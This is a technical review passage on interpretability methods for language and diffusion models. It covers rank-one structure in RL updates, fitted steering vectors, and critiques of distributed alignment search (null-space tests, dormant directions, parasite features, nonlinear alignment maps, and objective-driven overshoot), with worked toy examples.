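Ye, Dang and colleagues interpret the rank-one result differently in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (May 2026). They agree that the update's largest singular component carries most of the reasoning gain, but note that it is too small to have much effect unless it is rescaled. The update has one large singular value followed by a long tail of smaller ones, and the tail accounts for almost all of the update's squared size. They argue that this tail supports other abilities.

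Their evidence is that rank-one versions of most models did worse outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-R1, for example, fell from 78.2 to 74.6 on instruction following, from 74.3 to 71.2 on general knowledge, and from 77.4 to 73.2 on safety. But the rank-one scores are also below those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be the model it started from and scored 78.7, 74.6 and 78.3. If truncation had only removed helpful changes, the scores should have moved back towards those of the starting model. The enlarged top piece therefore probably does damage of its own, which the rest of the update may normally offset.

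Ye and colleagues also kept only the rescaled top piece after every ten steps of training on an arithmetic puzzle. The model earned lower rewards in training but did almost as well on test problems. They conclude that the other pieces mostly help the model fit its training problems. This is plausible, but they ran this comparison on only two models and one kind of puzzle.

The theoretical explanation offered is that each token's gradient is an outer product and so has rank one. This cannot explain why reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning, because each token's gradient has rank one there too, and a sum of many rank-one matrices can have any rank.

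A rank-one LoRA doesn't necessarily learn the same edit as the top rank-one component of a full fine-tuning update. When Ye and colleagues trained both on the same task, the cosine between the two matrices was near zero in every layer. For rank-one matrices, this cosine is the product of the cosine between the writing directions and the cosine between the reading directions, so it is near zero if either pair is nearly orthogonal. The writing directions agreed better than the reading directions.

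### One piece in every matrix

In these studies, "rank one" describes each weight matrix separately. Yu and colleagues edited 196 matrices, seven in each of 28 layers. They kept three rank-one components in each key and value matrix and 16 in each of the others, for a total of 2,408. Even with one component per matrix, the edit would contain about 1.15 million numbers, compared with 1,536 for a single steering vector in that model.

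The number of edited matrices would matter less if all the rank-one pieces wrote along the same direction. Removing a refusal direction from an 80-layer model also takes many rank-one changes, but they all delete the same direction v from the residual stream. The SVD of each reinforcement-learning update instead gives separate reading and writing directions, which need not match across matrices. In the 28-layer model, 56 of the edited matrices write directly to the residual stream, so with one rank-one piece each, they could write along up to 56 different directions. The other 140 matrices change attention weights, values or neuron activity, and their effects on the stream can vary with the context.

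To show that the whole update reduces to one direction, one would therefore have to measure its combined effect on hidden states, or replace it with a single vector and compare the behaviour. Cai and colleagues' result supports the weaker claim that a large update can be greatly compressed within each matrix and still improve reasoning.

### Fitted vectors in diffusion models

Meral, Oktay and colleagues tested constant shifts directly in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (November 2026). Diffusion transformers create images or video by removing noise in many steps. Reinforcement learning can make them better at tasks such as writing requested words in an image, which seems to require a different change for every prompt.

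Meral and colleagues froze the base model and added fixed vectors to the outputs of its blocks. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 47 such outputs, and each got four vectors, one for each combination of early or late steps and passes with or without the prompt. The 188 vectors contain about 289,000 numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA trained with reinforcement learning. They fitted the vectors to reproduce the LoRA-tuned model's output at each step, without using the reward.

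The vectors recovered 90.0–96.3% of the reward gain on six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% on two video models. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Meral and colleagues also tried other replacements for the update:

| Replacement | Share of gain in human preference score | Share of gain in text rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in hidden states | 61.0% | 21.5% |
| Rank-one truncation of the trained LoRA | 43.1% | 62.8% |
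| Fitted vectors | 90.8% | 94.4% |
| Fitted LoRA of the same size | 90.8% | 97.0% |
| Vectors trained with reinforcement learning | 103.6% | 104.6% |

The fitted vectors did much better than the low-rank copy, mainly, it seems, because they were fitted to the model's output, whereas truncation keeps whatever is largest in the weights. Their advantage may not come from being constant, since a fitted LoRA with the same number of parameters did about as well, although its effect depends on the input. On one of the video models, though, the LoRA recovered only 69.7%, compared with 111.9% for the vectors. The rank-one truncation was apparently not rescaled, which may be one reason it did so much worse than the truncations in Cai and colleagues' study.

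The average change in hidden states, which is usually used as the steering vector, also did poorly. For text rendering, almost all of the fitted vectors' benefit came from the part orthogonal to that average. A researcher who had tried only the average would have concluded that constant shifts cannot explain the gain. The fitted solution was also not unique, since two fits for text rendering, one starting from zero and one from the average, achieved nearly the same gain with a cosine of 0.33 between them.

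The frozen network makes the effect of the constant shift depend on the prompt, much as in Wang and colleagues' backdoor task. When Meral and colleagues made image tokens read the text tokens' keys and values from the unsteered model, the vectors kept only 20.5% of their gain in text rendering and 10.5% of their gain in preference score. The models trained with reinforcement learning also lost about three quarters of their gains under this intervention, so the vectors and the original update seem to work through the same route.

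The vectors worked less well when supervised fine-tuning had taught a model to draw a subject it did not know. For six fictional people, they recovered 68–83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA of the same size recovered more. Meral and colleagues therefore suggest that reinforcement learning mostly steers a model towards things it can already do. They also needed many vectors to reproduce an update. The smallest set they report had 23, which recovered 89.5% of the gain in text rendering and 73.7% of the gain in preference score.

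## When patching a learned direction misleads

When researchers fit vectors to a model's output, quite different vectors can work equally well, as the two fits for text rendering did. This hardly matters for controlling the model, but it matters a lot for distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS also fits a direction to the output, but researchers use it to find where a network stores a piece of information.

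### How DAS trains a direction

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose the algorithm computes an intermediate variable. We can run the algorithm on a base input, but set that variable to the value it has for a source input, and record the answer. DAS then searches for a subspace of hidden states in which an interchange between the same two inputs makes the network give the same answer.

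To do this, it multiplies both hidden states by an orthogonal matrix R, replaces the first few coordinates of the base with those of the source, and multiplies the result by R⁻¹. Gradient descent adjusts R while the network's own weights stay fixed. For a one-dimensional subspace, only one unit vector v matters, and the edit is the familiar interchange h_b + vvᵀ(h_s − h_b). *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) gives the loss for this case, which is in essence

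loss = −Σ log p(y | b, s, v)

Here p is the probability of the wanted answer y after an interchange along v from source s into base b, and the sum is over the training pairs. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of held-out pairs for which the network's answer after the interchange matches the algorithm's.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both its inputs are 1. Its hidden state is the input rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the two coordinates add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives the state (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). If the variable is the first input, an interchange from (1, 1) into (0, 1) should produce "true". The variable lies along v = (0.94, 0.34), a direction that involves both neurons, so patching single neurons misses it. Replacing only the first neuron gives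 (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the answer is "false". An interchange along v gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the answer is "true".

Even a subspace with a perfect score may not encode the variable being tested. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace with 100% interchange accuracy for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer inspection showed that the subspace encoded the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them.

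### A direction made of two unrelated parts

An interchange along v works only if the base and the source have different coordinates along v and moving the state along v affects the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that different parts of v can meet these two requirements. One part can be a disconnected direction, whose coordinate varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the other a dormant direction, which can affect the output but has nearly the same coordinate for every normal input. Patching along either one alone has little or no effect, but patching along their sum can work because the difference along the disconnected part determines how far the edit moves the state along the dormant part.

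The toy network takes a number x, multiplies it by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get the hidden state (x, 0, x), and takes the dot product with (0, 2, 1). The output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x, so the network copies its input. The first coordinate is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output.

Now take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and patch from an input x′ into x. The coordinates along v differ by (x′ − x)/√2, so the edit adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two coordinates. The state becomes

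((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. This is exactly what patching the third coordinate would produce, although the edit never touches the third coordinate. For x = 1 and x′ = 5, the results are:

| What the patch replaces | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second coordinates | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
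| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Coordinate along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Replacing the component along one line in the plane of the first two coordinates has the full effect, but replacing both coordinates has none. The effect of patching a small subspace can therefore disappear when the subspace is enlarged.

Training DAS for a large effect favours an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions. If v is cos α times the disconnected direction plus sin α times the dormant one, the patch moves the state along the dormant direction by cos α sin α times the difference between the inputs. This shift is largest when α is 45 degrees.

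### The name-prediction test in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Kevin Wang and others had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use the signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups but seemed to contribute very little.

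They trained one DAS direction in the values of that MLP's 3,072 neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The test sentences used a new template with new names, objects and places. Each patch came from the same sentence with the names swapped in the first clause, so a successful patch would make the model answer "John". They measured how much the patch reduced the difference between the two names' logits, which averages about 3.5 without a patch. A reduction of 100% means the average difference is zero, and a negative reduction means the patch made the model more confident in the right name.

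The null-space test splits v into a part in the null space of the MLP's output matrix and a part in its row space. The null-space part cannot affect anything downstream, so if v is genuine, patching along the row-space part alone should still work.

| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
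| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect in this test, and replacing the whole MLP's values made the model slightly better at the task. The two parts of the direction had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the theory predicts. The null-space part distinguished the two name orders much better than the row-space part.

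The residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect, which Tanyel and Ayvaz note was larger than the effect of patching the whole state. The comparison is not quite exact, because every direction in the residual stream is read by at least one later head. Makelov and colleagues instead used the 192 of 768 dimensions that three of the name-copying heads read, so this version of the test requires knowing in advance which heads matter. Other evidence also supports the direction. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive, and the only heads whose output along it differed between the two name orders were those already known to write the signal.

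Patching a larger subspace did not solve the problem. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62%. Splitting each of its directions into null-space and row-space parts, then patching all 200 resulting dimensions, lowered the reduction to 17%. The second patch still contains the original subspace and only stops variation in the null space from moving the state along the row space.

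### Does the test reject good directions too?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied the null-space test to the toy network's obviously correct direction, (0, 0, 1). This direction splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a row-space part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched from 5 into 1 using the row-space part, the output rose to 1.8 instead of 5, and this increase was only 20% of the original effect. By this test, the correct direction would count as an illusion. They add that hidden states normally vary in the null space of whatever component takes them as input, so there is no reason to expect a faithful direction to have no null-space part.

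The 20% depends on how one scales the row-space part. Wu and colleagues left it at its length of 0.45, but an interchange along a direction uses a unit vector. At unit length, the part is (0, 0.89, 0.45), the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5, so the whole effect survives. (They say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but it makes it vanish.)

Even with rescaling, the test fails in this network. There is only one output, so the row space is a single line and every direction with any row-space part passes, including (1, 1, 0)/√2. Without rescaling, (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the supposedly correct direction. Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails in the toy network, but this is weak evidence about GPT-2, where the MLP's row space has 768 dimensions. According to Wu and colleagues, the original code does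 rescale the parts, so using a shorter vector doesn't fully explain the drop to 13.5%.

There is a deeper problem with using the toy network as evidence for either side. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that its labels depend on the choice of axes. Take these three orthogonal directions as new axes:

(1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3

In these coordinates, the hidden state is x·(0.71, −1.22, 0) and the output weights are (1.41, 0, 1.73). The first coordinate carries x to the output, the second is disconnected and the third is dormant. The "illusory" direction is now the faithful one, and (0, 0, 1) is now a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction, although the network's behaviour hasn't changed. Calling (0, 0, 1) "obviously correct", and faulting the test for rejecting it, therefore assumes that the original neurons are special.

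Wu and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same freedom to choose axes. If the axes are (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1), the three coordinates contribute x, −x and x to the output, so none of them is dormant. On this reading, the network copies its input along several paths, two of which cancel, and a patch along one of them reveals real structure.

Makelov and colleagues accept that an MLP could contain two such cancelling signals, but think this is unlikely in GPT-2. Removing the problem with a rotation would require mixing an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, separate components that seem to do different jobs. Strong signals that cancel almost exactly are also probably rare. Their best evidence comes from an MLP with random weights. They trained a DAS direction in its neuron values and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This reduced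 the logit difference even more than the original MLP direction did. A random MLP has not learned anything about names, so the effect must come mainly from the MLP's position between the two groups of heads.

### Low accuracy and large logit changes

Wu and colleagues also object to the GPT-2 evidence. GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right, so they read an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. They had obtained around 85% in the language model Alpaca. When they repeated the GPT-2 experiment, they found similar scores, 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. Someone who relied on accuracy would therefore have dismissed the MLP direction rather than been misled by it.

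They argue that the logit measure exaggerates the effect. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference, even though the probability barely changes. This is true in principle, but the experiment started from an average logit difference of 3.5. A 46.7% reduction from there lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to about 6.5:1. Because several components share the signal, a single component that lowered the odds that much would matter.

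Wu and colleagues' results show that low accuracy does not prove that a component is irrelevant. Each attention head in layer 8 scored 0% on its own. When they used all the heads except one, though, leaving out head 6 or head 10 lowered accuracy the most, and earlier work had also identified these two heads as important.

The directions in Makelov and colleagues' first experiment generalised but rarely changed the model's answer. In their second experiment, on facts in GPT-2 XL, patches along learned MLP directions often changed the answer completely, for example from Paris to Rome for the Eiffel Tower. The effect vanished when they patched the whole MLP or only the direction's row-space part. But they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so they didn't test whether it generalised. Wu and colleagues reasonably say that such a direction need only mean "return the source's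 answer" and would probably not work for other facts.

### Why a patch is nearly a weight edit

The experiment on facts helps explain why, as Hase and colleagues found, ROME works even in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact. Let k_b and k_s be an MLP's neuron values for the base and the source, and let W be its output matrix. A patch along v changes the MLP's output by

r = (v·(k_s − k_b)) Wv

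A ROME update with the key k_b and this r changes the output for k_b by the same amount. Every one-dimensional patch between two prompts therefore has a rank-one weight edit with the same effect at that token. In the toy network, patching from 5 into 1 raises the output by 4. Adding (2, 0, 2) to the output weights (0, 2, 1) also raises it by 4, because (2, 2, 3)·(1, 0, 1) = 5.

The weight edit and the patch can differ on other inputs. For the input 2, the edited toy network returns 10, while a patch from 5 still returns 5. In GPT-2 XL, the weight edit also acts at every token, but Makelov and colleagues found that the edits and the patches changed the model's answers by almost the same amount.

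A patch can only approximate a ROME weight update u kᵀ. The patch replaces the neuron values x with x − (v·x)v, where v need not have unit length and is chosen to give nearly the same effect as the update. ROME changes the MLP's output by (k·x)u, and the patch changes it by −(v·x)Wv, where W is the MLP's output matrix. So Wv has to point along u, which fixes the row-space part of v up to its length, and v·x has to track −k·x, which the null-space part is chosen to achieve. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the patch closely matched ROME. Without the null-space part, it achieved less than a thousandth of the largest possible rise in the new answer's probability.

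Such an edit can work in an MLP that doesn't store the fact, as long as the MLP meets two conditions. Its neuron values must differ between subjects, which they usually do because its input differs. Its output matrix must also be able to write the vector that produces the new answer. GPT-2 Small's output matrices have full rank, so they can write any vector. Most MLPs between the subject and the answer probably meet both conditions. Makelov and colleagues don't consider such an edit spurious, because its purpose is to change the model.

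### Harmless and harmful departures from normal states

Moving along a dormant direction puts the hidden state somewhere it never goes in normal use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues show that such departures are common. Suppose normal states fill a disc of radius 1. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The researchers prove that enough patches of this kind will produce a state outside almost any region other than a box aligned with the axes. They also compared edited and normal states for three common methods: adding an average difference, reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS. The edited states were further from the normal ones than two sets of normal states were from each other.

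When a patch moves activations away from their usual values, the departure is harmless for many purposes if nothing downstream responds to it. The departure may lie in a null space, or a nonlinear network may be unaffected by it, as when it changes the size of a coordinate but only the sign matters. It may still undermine a narrower claim about the computation between the patch and the output.

A departure does harm when it switches on a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues give an example with four hidden coordinates and three neurons, each of which outputs zero if its total input is negative:

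- neuron 1 receives 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- neuron 2 receives h₂ − 0.5
- neuron 3 receives h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network answers "A" if any neuron is active. The normal A states are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates neuron 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates neuron 2. The normal B states, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate no neurons. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers "A", as it should if the steering vector works. But this answer comes entirely from neuron 3, which is inactive for every normal state.

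The hidden pathway can also produce abnormal outputs that the original test would miss. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, "C", which depends partly on neuron 3 and partly on a number supplied by the context. The edited state still gives "A" when this number is 0, but at 0.9 it gives "C", which no normal state would give in that context. They therefore recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far the edited states depart from normal ones.

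They also tried to prevent departures by adding a second term to the DAS loss, which pulls each edited state towards the average of normal states that have the intended values of the variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term brought edited states closer to normal ones without lowering interchange accuracy. In a small synthetic task, training on a version of this term alone made the learned subspaces work better on classes left out of training. The method is promising, but reducing the average distance does not rule out an active hidden pathway.

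The size of an edited state is a poor guide to whether the patch is misleading. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that an interchange along a direction never moves the state further than replacing it entirely would. In the toy network, the patched state (3, 2, 1) has length 3.7, between the base's 1.4 and the source's 7.1. The problem is visible only in the second coordinate, which is 2 here but always zero on normal inputs.

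### Why unrestricted maps make the test empty

DAS assumes that the variable occupies a linear subspace. One could drop this assumption by replacing the orthogonal matrix with any invertible function, called an alignment map, that transforms the hidden state before the interchange and transforms it back afterwards. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any network and any algorithm for the task, some alignment map makes the two match perfectly.

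The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states.
3. At each layer, some hidden state leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that the hidden state identifies the input, and the third means that some hidden state produces each answer the algorithm requires. An unrestricted map can therefore work like a lookup table, identifying the inputs from their hidden states and returning a state that produces the answer the algorithm would give after the interchange. A perfect score then reflects what the map can do and provides no evidence of how the network computes.

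Sutter and colleagues went further than the theorem in their experiments by finding such maps for networks that can't do the task. They trained maps on the name-prediction task in the Pythia language models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. A map that was itself an invertible neural network reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map of this kind scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. The scores of linear maps tracked the model's real performance more closely, although they were sometimes higher.

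Flexible maps can also hide differences between layers. In a small network that judges whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, the intermediate results were easy to find with linear maps in the first layers but much harder to find in the third. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared.

Testing on new inputs is a partial safeguard against misleading results. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map had low accuracy on the new names. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that one can learn it from limited data or apply it to new inputs. The random-weight results are therefore a good reason to test on new names and templates, as Makelov and colleagues did.

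Restricting the map to linear functions also helps, but it assumes that networks represent variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a variable nonlinearly and using it in its computation, though small recurrent networks provide examples. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses only linear subspaces for this reason, and counts only the part of their effect that exceeds the effect of a random subspace.

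### Linear maps can join two active directions

A linear map can connect features that the network keeps separate, even when neither direction is dormant. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin with a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" for singular and plural subjects. They add one neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. The new model behaves exactly like the old one, and gender plays no part in its choice of verb.

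Suppose the gender neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the number coordinate is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The states for "man" and "woman" are (−2, −1) and (2, −1). An interchange along (1, 1)/√2 from "woman" into "man" gives (0, 1), so the model now writes "are". The patch makes it look as though the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural.

This case differs from Makelov and colleagues' in two ways. The model uses the number coordinate all the time, and the patch sets it to its ordinary plural value, so checking for unusual values along that direction would reveal nothing. The patch also connects two different concepts, whereas the GPT-2 patch used a disconnected signal about the same concept.

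The null-space test would detect the problem in the constructed example, because the extra neuron has no outgoing connections. The test probably won't work as easily in real models, because many directions distinguish men from women without affecting the verb, but few of them will lie exactly in the null space of everything downstream.

Sutter and colleagues report that DAS found such parasite features in trained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. This partly fills the gap left by the dispute over GPT-2, because the problem no longer depends on a dormant direction or on a map that can compute anything. They conclude that a feature must match the algorithm under interchanges to be faithful, but that a match does not prove it is.

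## Comparing a learned direction with the whole hidden state

A direction trained with DAS often changes a model's output more than whole-state patching does, although the whole state includes everything the direction carries. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks, such as choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject. It scored each patch by how far it moved the log odds towards the answer that fits the source sentence. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculated that the median DAS score was 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on model size.

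In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, the gap was sometimes very large. On one task, the model chooses between "ever" and "never" and is right only 38% of the time. Whole-state patching scored 0.10 on this task, and DAS scored 5.50.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) reported a smaller excess in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They patched sentiment directions between positive and negative film reviews and scored the effect on a scale where 100% means that the output moves all the way to what the other review produces. In Pythia-1.4b, a direction from logistic regression scored 71.1% and a DAS direction scored 109.8%.

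Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that most of the excess in these scores comes from the training objective rather than from DAS isolating the concept from interfering information.

### Whole-state patching as a reference

Let z be the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the base's answer. If the base is "The author near the senators" and the source is "The authors near the senators", z is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose z is −3 for the base and 3 for the source, so the total effect of changing the input, T, is 6. A patch with an effect of 2T would raise z to 9, which makes the odds of "are" over "is" about 8,100:1, compared with about 20:1 for the source.

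At some sites, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call complete cuts, whole-state patching has an effect of exactly T. One kind of complete cut is all token positions at one layer, when the two inputs have the same length. The other is the readout, the last layer's state at the last token. Everything after a complete cut depends on the input only through the patched states, so the rest of the run is identical to the source run.

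Most studies patch a single position at a middle layer. Later layers also read the other positions, so the patch replaces only part of the information they use, and the effect of patching the whole state there, G, has to be measured. G is usually smaller than the total effect, T, but in Pythia-410m, patching the adjective and the verb of a film review produced about 120% of T at two layers. A learned direction should therefore be compared with G at the same site. Whole-state patching involves no training, so it transfers only what the network computed for the source.

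### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of z with respect to the state. To first order, adding a small vector to the state changes z by the dot product of w with that vector. An interchange along a unit vector d adds d(d·Δ), so its effect is

(w·d)(d·Δ) = dᵀ(wΔᵀ)d

A matrix and its transpose give the same value in this expression, so one can replace wΔᵀ by the average of the two. Averaging over all pairs of inputs then gives a symmetric matrix

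M = E[½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ)]

and the mean effect of the interchange is dᵀMd. As d varies over all unit vectors, dᵀMd takes every value between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M. The network and the inputs fix this range before any training takes place.

The effects of a full set of orthogonal directions add up to the sum of M's diagonal entries. This sum equals the average of w·Δ, which is the first-order effect of patching the whole state. One direction therefore has a larger effect than the whole state exactly when the effects of the remaining directions add up to a negative number. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved these statements in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

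They compute w at the midpoint between the base and source states, which makes the estimate for the whole state more accurate. For example, if z = h² and h goes from 1 to 3, the true change is 8. The gradient at the midpoint is 4 and gives 4 × 2 = 8, while the gradient at the base is 2 and gives only 2 × 2 = 4.

Their two-dimensional example has Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The input changes only the first coordinate, but the output depends on both. M has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), and its eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207.

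| What the patch replaces | Change in the state | Effect on z |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The part along (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The part along the best direction, (0.92, 0.38) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The part orthogonal to the best direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The inputs differ only along the direction (1, 0), so that direction has the same effect as the whole hidden state. The best direction lies halfway between Δ and w. It has a larger effect only because it moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although that coordinate is the same for both inputs. The orthogonal part has a negative effect because it moves the second coordinate back.

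If w = (0, 1) instead, the output doesn't depend on the only coordinate that changes, so patching the whole state has no effect. But patching along the direction (1, 1)/√2 moves the state by (0.5, 0.5) and has an effect of 1/2. This direction combines a disconnected part and a dormant part, like the one Makelov and colleagues warned about.

When w points the same way for every pair, the largest possible effect depends only on the angle θ between w and the average change in the state:

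largest effect / effect of the whole = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

At 45 degrees this gives 1.207, as in the example. In language models, on tasks with two possible answers, the median angle at the readout was 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. Most of the difference between two states is unrelated to the choice between two particular words, so a trained direction can usually have a much larger effect than the whole hidden state.

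The average change in the state and the direction of w each have the same effect as the whole hidden state. Only a mixture of the two has a larger effect, and nothing steers a method toward that mixture unless its objective rewards a larger effect.

### Changing only the training objective

The usual DAS loss, cross-entropy, decreases as the effect gets larger. It reaches zero only when the model is certain of the source's answer, and the model is rarely certain even when it reads the real source sentence. Tigges and colleagues trained on the logit difference, which has no upper limit.

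Tanyel and Ayvaz tested how the objective affects the results on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included sentiment, facts about cities and people, the name-prediction task, and all 29 tasks from CausalGym. They trained one-dimensional DAS at the readout, where the whole state's effect is exactly T, and started training on each objective from the same three random directions. After they excluded some cases, such as tasks with too few test pairs, 1,168 combinations of model and task remained.

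With cross-entropy, DAS significantly exceeded T in 1,103 of them, and the median effect in each model was between 1.64T and 3.00T. When a squared error that penalised any difference from each pair's own total effect replaced cross-entropy, the learned directions ended up a median of 3.0% away from T. The data, the network and the starting directions were the same, so this is strong evidence that the objective causes most of the excess at the readout.

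Some of the exceptions support the same explanation. In 27 cases, a direction with an effect above T existed, but cross-entropy DAS did not significantly exceed T. All 27 came from tasks where the base's answer was always "ever", to which the models gave a median probability of less than 1%. A direction can raise z a lot by making "ever" even less likely, but this barely lowers the cross-entropy because the probability is already low.

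Testing on held-out data does not remove the excess, because the same overshoot can occur on every input. On the two-name version of the name-prediction task, DAS exceeded T in all 13 cases when the test sentences used new templates. Using a larger model does not remove the excess either. Within the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the effect of cross-entropy DAS relative to T was 16–29% higher in the largest of three sizes than in the smallest.

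### Effects at sites where the whole state has none

For 78 of the tasks, the researchers patched the six smallest models at every second layer, one region of the sentence at a time, such as the subject or the verb. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 (90%) of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input could reach.

Because some information might matter only in combination with another part of the sentence, they also patched each site together with one other region at the same layer, subtracted the effect of patching the other region alone, and used the result if it was larger. Even so, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect at 4,630 sites. At 4,300 of these, DAS moved the output towards the source's answer, significantly further than whole-state patching did. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04T,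 but one in ten was larger than 0.43T.

Much of the excess depends on attention. For example, one task changes the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" from positive to negative. At layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole state at the verb had an effect of 0.09T, while patching only the DAS direction had an effect of 0.86T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention weights at their base-run values, the DAS effect fell to 0.09T. The direction had worked mainly by making the last token attend more to the verb.

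The algebra above shows how this can happen. A head's attention score for a token is roughly a linear function of that token's state, so the gradient of the score can take the place of w. Even if the difference between the two inputs has no effect on the score, a mixture of that difference and the gradient can raise it. Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58% of the total excess of DAS over whole-state patching, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect under the same freeze.

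*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu, 2026) provides independent evidence that training tends to find such routes. Liu planted pathways in pretrained language models that stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, so he could tell exactly which patches depended on them. When the planted pathways were visible in individual neurons, 81–100% of DAS's successes on a gender task came mostly through them. DAS still succeeded when Liu kept it away from the subspace that the model actually used. Planted pathways may be easier to find than natural ones, so these percentages probably do not carry over to ordinary models.

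### Matching the source's output distribution

CDAS, which Yuntai Bao and others proposed in 2026, changes the objective of DAS to avoid overshooting. It uses the same interchange but trains the direction so that the patched model's probabilities for all next tokens match those of the source run. It measures the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

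Suppose the source sentence gives "are" a probability of 0.9 and "is" a probability of 0.1. If the patch raises "are" from 0.9 to 0.99, cross-entropy falls from 0.105 to 0.010, so training on cross-entropy favours the larger effect. The CDAS loss is zero at 0.9 and rises if the patch raises the probability of "are" further.

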